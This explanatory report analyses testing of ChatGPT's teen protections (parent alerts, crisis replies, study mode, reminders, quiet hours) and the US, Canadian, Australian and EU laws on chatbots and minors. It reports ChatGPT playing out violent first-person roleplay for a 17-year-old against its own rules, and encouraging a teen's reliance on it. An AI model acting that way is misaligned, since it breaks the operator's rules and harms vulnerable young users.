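The remaining failures are stronger evidence if more of the accounts were past the wait, but the Institute did not say how many were. If OpenAI's system alerted parents in one such conversation out of five, the chance of 13 failures in a row would be about 5%, so 13 valid tests would be fairly strong evidence that the true rate was lower. With only six valid tests, the chance of six failures would be about 26%, so bad luck could plausibly explain them, but even then the results would not suggest that the alerts are dependable.

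### Do alerts depend on an account's history?

Only accounts on which testers had discussed sensitive topics for weeks produced alerts, so the Institute concluded that alerts appear to depend on accumulated history and not on how serious a single conversation is. The evidence fits that explanation but does not establish it, because the accounts differed in other ways. Those that produced alerts were paid, while the new accounts were free and some were still in the waiting period.

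The dates raise a further doubt about whether the alerts depended on how much history the account had. The first alert in the second round came from testing on 28 August, three days after that round began. If the testers had not used the account before, it had only a few days of history. The alert about disordered eating came from testing on 11 September. The Institute says OpenAI had switched on that type of alert only the day before, so its timing may have had nothing to do with the account's history.

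Heavy use could also produce more alerts even if they don't depend on an account's history, because each message is another chance to trigger one. The two heavily used accounts received four alerts for 792 crisis-level prompts, or about one for every 200. Suppose that every such prompt has a one-in-200 chance of triggering an alert, and that testers sent 20 of them on each of 13 new accounts (the 20 and the 13 are invented). They would expect about 1.3 alerts from the 260 prompts, but would still have about a 27% chance of receiving none.

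That calculation is rough. OpenAI may hold back repeat alerts, which would mean the real chance per message is higher than one in 200. The new accounts also contained long, escalating conversations, and a system that responds to severity should have caught these more easily than separate prompts. But the calculation shows that the pattern the testers saw could have more than one cause.

Under either explanation, parents would usually get no alert when a teenager discloses a crisis for the first time. If alerts require a long history, parents would get none. If each serious message has a one-in-200 chance of triggering an alert, a conversation with 20 of them would produce one only about 10% of the time.

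The Institute also suggested that a teenager who had used ChatGPT for months, but only for homework and hobbies, might be no better protected than one with a new account. It did not test such an account. Researchers could do so by holding the same crisis conversation on three sets of accounts: new ones, ones with months of ordinary use, and ones with earlier talk of self-harm. All would need the same subscription and a link at least a day old. If only the third set produced alerts, the evidence for the Institute's explanation would be much stronger.

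### What did ChatGPT tell teenagers in a crisis?

Because so many teenagers have no linked parent, ChatGPT's replies matter more than the alerts for most users. The Institute compared the replies to the 201 prompts that the psychiatrists thought called for a crisis resource. Both rounds used 13-year-olds' linked accounts.

| The reply included | Before the launch | After the launch |
|---|---|---|
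| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| A specific medical or mental-health professional | 68% | 58% |
| Any hotline, professional or general medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouragement to involve a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

The fall from 77% to 74% is about six prompts and could easily be chance. The type of help changed more clearly. ChatGPT more often sent teenagers to an adult they trusted and less often to a hotline. Even for suicide and self-harm, the share of replies that included a hotline fell from 88% before the launch to 77% after. For depression, it fell from 63% to 3%. Replies about drugs and alcohol improved from 4% to 58%.

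ChatGPT also stopped asking most of the questions that would help it judge how urgent a situation was, such as whether the teenager felt faint. Almost every reply to the 201 prompts contained a question in the first round, but only 13% did in the second. The second-round replies were about half as long, which may help someone in distress, but they used harder words, and on matched prompts the average reading level rose from about eighth to tenth grade.

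The clinicians still judged much of the advice sound. ChatGPT generally refused to help with suicide, self-harm or disordered eating, and it consistently refused sexual and romantic roleplay when testers asked for it directly. It was less firm about violence. On a 17-year-old's account, it said it would keep a carnival shooting scene non-graphic, then played it out in the first person. OpenAI's rules for under-18s forbid such violent roleplay even when it is non-graphic.

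Torney told Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*, that the new version "isn't actually acting that differently" from the old one on alerts, friend-like behaviour and learning. The tests support this for friend-like behaviour. The Institute tried 168 prompts about relationships and growing up on accounts for a 13-year-old and a 17-year-old, and the replies barely changed between the two rounds. When a tester wrote that friends thought she talked to ChatGPT too much, it answered in both rounds, "You don't have to stop talking to me." The crisis replies did change, partly for the better.

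OpenAI disputes the finding on hotlines. It told Fried that its own, larger dataset showed an increase in hotline resources displayed to under-18s during the tests. Both findings could be true if more teenagers discussed a crisis in September, as schools returned. OpenAI could then have displayed hotlines more often in total but in a smaller share of the replies that needed them. It would have to publish that share to answer the Institute.

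### Homework help, break reminders and quiet hours

The homework protections were easy to get around. Testers asked ChatGPT to complete 40 assignments on each of two accounts, one for a 13-year-old and one for a 17-year-old. With Study Mode off, the new homework reminder appeared in 91% of attempts after the launch. ChatGPT then did the assignment every time, compared with about 80% of the time before the launch.

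Study Mode usually guided the testers through the work, but it often offered a button marked "Show me the answer". During study hours set by a parent, the button appeared in 43% of replies to the 13-year-old. A teenager could also leave Study Mode by deleting the "@study" tag that ChatGPT adds to each message.

OpenAI confirmed to Fried that it intentionally lets teenagers leave Study Mode during study hours. It said it chose flexibility over a lock after consulting education experts and teenagers. That choice is defensible for a study tool, but it gives parents less control than the name might suggest. The tests show what happens when a teenager wants the answer, but not how many real teenagers leave Study Mode to get it.

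Testers saw only two break reminders in nearly 2,000 prompts, both in single chats of more than 150 messages. They saw none in three-hour sessions of close to 400 prompts spread over several chats. This suggests that ChatGPT was counting the length of each chat and not the teenager's total time, which conflicts with the rule CNN reported in August, that reminders appear after 90 minutes of activity within three hours. If the testers are right, a teenager who opens a new chat for each subject could spend a whole evening on ChatGPT without a reminder.

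Quiet hours were the strongest of these controls. ChatGPT shut down at the scheduled time, and the teenager could not open a chat. But the schedule followed the clock on the teenager's device, so changing the time zone bypassed it. OpenAI could fix this by using the time zone the parent had chosen.

### Has anyone tested the ban notice?

No one outside OpenAI appears to have published a test of the ban notice. The Institute's testers posed as four teenagers, none of whom threatened anyone else. The carnival scene was fiction, which OpenAI says should not trigger a notice.

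Earlier tests cannot show whether the ban notice works, because OpenAI introduced it only in July 2026. The Family Online Safety Institute tried OpenAI's first parental controls on a simulated teen account in November 2025 and, according to TechRepublic, found problems with age checks, slow enforcement, exposure to risky content and purchases within chats. Common Sense Media rated ChatGPT "High Risk" overall in October 2025 and its mental-health support "Unacceptable Risk" the following month. It has since expanded its tests, so the change in the overall rating does not mean that ChatGPT became less safe.

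The results for self-harm alerts do not show how well the ban notice works. OpenAI has a record of each account it closes, so it could send the notice automatically and almost every time. But a system that misses explicit talk of suicide might also miss threats, and if OpenAI never bans the teenager, the parent gets no notice. OpenAI also applies the wait of a few hours to safety notifications in general, so a parent might not hear about a ban that happens soon after linking.

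Outsiders would find it hard to test the notice without OpenAI's help. They would have to break the company's rules convincingly enough to lose their accounts, and a realistic threat could lead OpenAI to call the police about a person who does not exist. OpenAI could solve this by giving independent testers marked accounts that are never referred to the police. Reviewers would see the marking only after making their decision, so they would treat these accounts like any other.

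Such a trial should include threats of different seriousness, as well as violent stories and angry remarks that should not lead to a ban. Testers could then measure how many threats OpenAI catches, how many harmless chats lead to bans, and how often and how quickly parents are notified of a ban. Measuring how often parents are notified would not take many accounts. If 60 bans on linked accounts all led to notices, the true failure rate would be unlikely to exceed about 5%.

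## Which of these measures do laws require?

Most of OpenAI's measures for teenagers are voluntary in December 2026. California requires break reminders for minors if ChatGPT counts as a companion chatbot under its law. No American law appears to require OpenAI to tell parents about bans or refer users to the police. In 2027, a second California law will require age checks and a default limit of two hours a day.

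The table covers California, where OpenAI has its headquarters and where the rules on chatbots and minors are unusually detailed.

| Measure | Required in December 2026? | What changes in 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Ban notice to a parent | No | Nothing |
| Self-harm alert to a parent | No | From July, one of two permitted responses to an imminent risk |
| Police referral | No | Nothing |
| Break reminders | Yes, at least every three hours for known minors | From July, "usage reminders" with no set interval |
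| Quiet hours | No | Nothing |
| Daily or session time limits | No | From July, two hours a day and one hour a session by default |
| Age estimation | No | Companies must determine users' ages or protect everyone as a child |

### SB 243 and the three-hour reminder

California's first companion-chatbot law, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026 (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Under the law's text (LegiScan, *Bill Text*, 2025), a company must have a published protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content for users of any age. If it knows that a user is a minor, it must also disclose that the chatbot is AI and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images. It must remind the minor at least every three hours of continuing use that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever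 is greater.

The law does not require age verification, although SiliconANGLE also wrote that it does. A teenager who gives their real age is a known minor, but one who claims to be 25 probably isn't. It is unclear whether an age-prediction estimate would count as knowing that a user is a minor.

ChatGPT probably falls under SB 243, which defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives adaptive, human-like responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by sustaining a relationship over several interactions. ChatGPT can draw on earlier chats, and some teenagers use it for company. The law exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service, productivity or technical assistance, but people use ChatGPT for much more.

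OpenAI could argue for a narrower reading. The Assembly Committee on Judiciary's analysis of the later bill, *SB 1119* (2026), describes companion chatbots as systems marketed specifically for emotional support, friendship or romance, and OpenAI markets ChatGPT as a general assistant. However, the law's definition does not mention marketing, and Bellan's *California becomes first state to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2025) reported that SB 243 covers large laboratories such as OpenAI. The company seems to expect the later law, which uses the same definition, to cover it too, since its letter to Governor Gavin Newsom about that law referred to "a safe, age-appropriate ChatGPT experience for teens".

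OpenAI's reminders are meant to be more frequent than SB 243 requires. CNN reported that 90 minutes of activity within three hours triggers one, so a teenager using ChatGPT continuously should see a reminder in half the time the law allows. But the Youth AI Safety Institute saw none in three-hour sessions spread over several chats. That does not prove a violation, because the law requires the first reminder only at the three-hour mark and does not define a "continuing" interaction. A six-hour test across several chats would be more informative, because if no reminder appeared, OpenAI would have to argue that opening a new chat restarts the three-hour period.

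OpenAI's original pop-up would not have met SB 243's requirements for minors, because it did not mention that the chatbot was AI. OpenAI's help page describes newer reminders that do.

Other states have similar laws. New York has required companion chatbots to detect signs of suicidal thoughts and regularly disclose that they are AI since November 2025, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026), and laws in Washington and Oregon take effect on 1 January 2027. Gluck and Fryc's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026), from the Future of Privacy Forum, counts about 126 chatbot bills in 37 states this year. It lists disclosure requirements ranging from every 30 minutes to once a day.

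### Adam's Law and the two-hour limit

Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, on 10 September 2026. Most of its protections start on 1 July 2027, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026). Companies will then have to limit minors by default to one hour of companion chatbot use per continuous session and two hours a day across all of a company's chatbots. Only a parent will be able to change these limits, and they stay in place if no parent has linked an account.

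OpenAI lists no such daily allowance now, so it will have to build one for California. Unlike quiet hours, the limits will apply without any action from a parent. They will apply to 17-year-olds as well as 13-year-olds.

Under the California default, the 15-year-old who does homework with ChatGPT from 8:30 to 9:45 in the evening and chats with it from 10:30 to 11:30 would have her first session end at 9:30. If she takes a short break and then finishes the last 15 minutes of homework, she has 45 minutes left for the later chat, which ends at 11:15. She loses only 15 minutes, compared with an hour under quiet hours that start at ten. It is unclear how long her break would have to be, because the law does not define a continuous session.

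Few teenagers may reach the daily limit, given the average of under 15 minutes a day that OpenAI reported.

SB 1119 deletes SB 243's three-hour rule on break reminders without delaying the deletion, and California laws normally take effect on 1 January of the following year. The replacement rule on "usage reminders" does not apply until July. Unless legislators correct this drafting problem, California will have no specific break-reminder requirement for the first half of 2027.

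#### What parents must be told

When a company finds a credible and imminent threat that a minor will attempt suicide or self-harm, a California law requires it to notify a linked parent, give the minor a direct connection to a crisis line, or both. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reported that companies will have to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, but the law lets them provide the crisis line connection instead. If a company later learns that a minor has died or seriously harmed themselves because of their conversations with the chatbot, it must notify a parent where practicable.

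A company that chooses to alert a parent must also tell the minor. It should not send the alert if that would risk serious harm to the child. OpenAI lists no such exception for its notices on its help page.

SB 1119 has no equivalent rule for violence against others. It requires reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from encouraging a child to hurt someone, but it does not require a company that bans a teenager for planning an attack to tell a parent or the police.

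#### Ages and data

SB 1119 also requires companies to determine users' ages or give everyone the protections meant for children. The section on age has no delayed start date, so it appears to take effect in January, six months before most of those protections. Companies must first use an age bracket from the operating system or app store, and otherwise fall back on another state age-assurance rule. The age bracket from a phone that a parent set up could identify a teenager whom OpenAI's age prediction misses, but a teenager on a parent's laptop might still look like an adult.

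The data rules could affect OpenAI's default setting that lets it use linked teenagers' conversations to improve its models. From July 2027, a company may use minors' personal information from a companion chatbot only for limited purposes, such as providing or maintaining the service, protecting safety and complying with the law. Training a future model on a teenager's chats seems hard to fit within those purposes, though OpenAI could argue that training helps maintain ChatGPT.

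Public prosecutors will be able to seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. A child who suffers actual harm from certain violations, or a parent acting for the child, can also sue. Independent auditors must check large companies by the start of 2029, but the public will see only a high-level summary.

#### From a ballot measure to a law

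OpenAI's lobbyists had earlier opposed a similar California bill that Newsom vetoed in October 2025, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*. On 9 January 2026, OpenAI and Common Sense Media dropped their competing ballot measures and backed a joint one, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. It would have required age assurance, parental controls and limits on emotional manipulation. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Child Safety Group Back Compromise California Measure* (2026) reported that it also included some alerts to parents.

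The legislature acted before the November election. In August, *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety* (O'Leary, 2026) described SB 1119 as building on earlier work, including the ballot measure. O'Leary listed the requirements that OpenAI strongly supports, including age determination, audits and tools for parents to limit use. The list did not include the default limits of one and two hours. O'Leary also wrote that further study during implementation could improve key provisions.

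### Proposals in Congress and the FTC's inquiry

The Senate's GUARD Act would go much further than California. Medill, Northwestern University's journalism school, reported that the bill would ban AI companions for minors, require all chatbots to verify users' ages and let prosecutors charge companies whose chatbots harm children. The criminal penalties would cover chatbots that solicit minors to commit violence or self-harm, according to Senator Hawley's office (*Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee*, 2026). The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill 22–0 at the end of April 2026, sending it to the full Senate.

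The age checks would apply to ChatGPT. The ban might too, depending on how the final law defines a companion. A broad definition could end OpenAI's policy of giving teenagers access, while a narrow one might affect only services built around simulated friends and partners.

The CHATBOT Act would instead require companies to get a parent's consent before a teenager uses a chatbot, set up "family accounts" and turn on the most protective settings by default, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz, Schatz’s CHATBOT Act Advances to the Senate Floor*. The committee approved the bill on 5 August 2026. If the consent system connected parents to their teenagers' accounts, OpenAI could send ban notices to far more families than it can under voluntary linking. But a teenager whose parent refused consent, or was abusive, could lose access.

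The same committee advanced the Kids Online Safety Act that day (Liu, 2026, *Senate Committee Advances Four Bills Aimed at Protecting Children Online*). The bill includes a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. The House had passed its own package in June by 267 to 117, but without the duty of care that senators consider essential (Stanciuc, 2026, *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*). Any bill that does not become law before the new Congress meets in January 2027 will have to start again.

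The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, opened an inquiry into chatbots and minors in September 2025. It ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI's owner, to explain how they test for harm to young users, enforce age limits and handle personal data. The FTC used its power to conduct studies, which lets it require companies to answer questions but not to change their products. It could use the answers in a later enforcement case.

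### Canada, Australia and Europe

OpenAI's promises to the Canadian government after Tumbler Ridge were not legal duties. Canada's federal privacy law allows a company to disclose personal information without consent in an emergency that threatens someone's life, health or security, but does not require it to. British Columbia is asking a court to order changes to how OpenAI handles dangerous conversations, so a judge could impose a duty without a new statute.

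Since December 2025, Australia has required major social media platforms to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from having accounts. That law targets services where users interact with one another, which they do not do in an ordinary ChatGPT conversation. Separate industry codes that took effect in March 2026 cover some AI chatbots. They require protections against sexual and self-harm content for under-18s, including age checks for riskier services. The codes mainly govern what minors can see, not how long they spend online or what companies tell their parents.

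The European Union comes closest to requiring police referrals. Its Digital Services Act covers hosting services, which store information that users provide, at their request. A hosting service must promptly tell the authorities if it learns of information suggesting that a crime threatening someone's life or safety has happened or is likely to happen. ChatGPT stores users' chats, but its main function is to generate replies, so lawyers could disagree about whether the duty applies. If it does, OpenAI's "imminent and credible" threshold may be too high, because the European rule does not require the danger to be imminent.

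When a company relies on consent to process a child's data, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation sets the age for consenting without a parent at 16, but countries may lower it to 13. Germany has kept 16, while Sweden uses 13. A company can instead rely on its "legitimate interests", which is a possible basis for training models, but it must weigh them against the user's rights, particularly if the user is a child. Since October 2025, Italy has also required parental consent before a child under 14 uses AI. A 13-year-old there therefore needs a parent's consent to use ChatGPT, even though they meet OpenAI's general minimum age of 13.

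### Does OpenAI have a duty to warn?

US federal law requires online services to report apparent child sexual abuse material. For threats of violence, the Stored Communications Act allows but does not require the services it covers to disclose messages to the authorities in an emergency involving a risk of death or serious injury. Anyone who argues that OpenAI had to report a dangerous user must therefore rely on negligence law, starting in California with *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*.

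In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar told a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, that he intended to kill a young woman. He did not name her, but the psychologist could easily have identified her as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who detained Poddar briefly and released him. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and Poddar killed her two months later.

The California Supreme Court ruled in 1976 that therapists must use reasonable care to protect an intended victim. The duty arises when a therapist concludes, or should have concluded by the standards of the profession, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence. Depending on the facts, reasonable care could mean warning the victim, calling the police or taking other steps. People generally have no duty to protect a stranger from someone else's violence, but the court made an exception because of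 the "special relationship" between therapist and patient. California later limited therapists' liability to serious threats against a reasonably identifiable victim. A therapist can now meet the duty by making reasonable efforts to tell both the victim and the police about the threat.

The families from Tumbler Ridge can argue that OpenAI was in a comparable position. Users confide in ChatGPT, and OpenAI's staff had reviewed the conversations before the ban. OpenAI could also have called the police with little effort.

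However, OpenAI's reviewers had no professional relationship with the shooter. Reviewers mostly see text from a stranger, without a therapist's opportunity to ask follow-up questions. A broad duty could lead companies to report thousands of harmless users to avoid being sued. It could also discourage companies from monitoring conversations, since a company that never looks at them can more easily say it did not know.

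The case for a duty to warn is strongest after a human reviewer has found a specific threat against a named person. The company then knows of the danger and can easily warn someone. The case is much weaker for a conversation that only software has flagged. OpenAI argues that the American lawsuits belong in Canada, where the law may differ. In *Smith v. Jones* (1999), the Supreme Court of Canada allowed a psychiatrist to disclose a clear, serious and imminent danger to an identifiable group, but did not establish a general duty to do so.

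A duty to tell parents would be harder to derive from these cases. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a county released a juvenile offender into his mother's custody although he had said he would kill a young child in the neighbourhood. He killed a boy within a day. The California Supreme Court held that the county had no duty to warn the police, local parents or the mother, largely because he had not threatened an identifiable victim. The county was a public body making a decision about custody, so the case does not settle what a private company must do. But the ruling would help OpenAI in a case where a teenager had threatened only "someone at school".

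A duty to tell the police protects the potential victim, whatever the user's age, and alerts people who can investigate or make an arrest. A duty to tell parents would apply only to minors and would depend on the parents acting. A ban notice alone would not satisfy a *Tarasoff*-style duty, because it does not name the person in danger.

Legislators who wanted to require ban notices could adapt the self-harm provision in SB 1119. They could limit the rule to bans that a person has reviewed, keep the exception for dangerous parents, and remove the option of offering a crisis line instead of an alert. The existing provision covers only linked accounts, so they would also have to decide whether a company must look for the parent of a teenager whose account was never linked.
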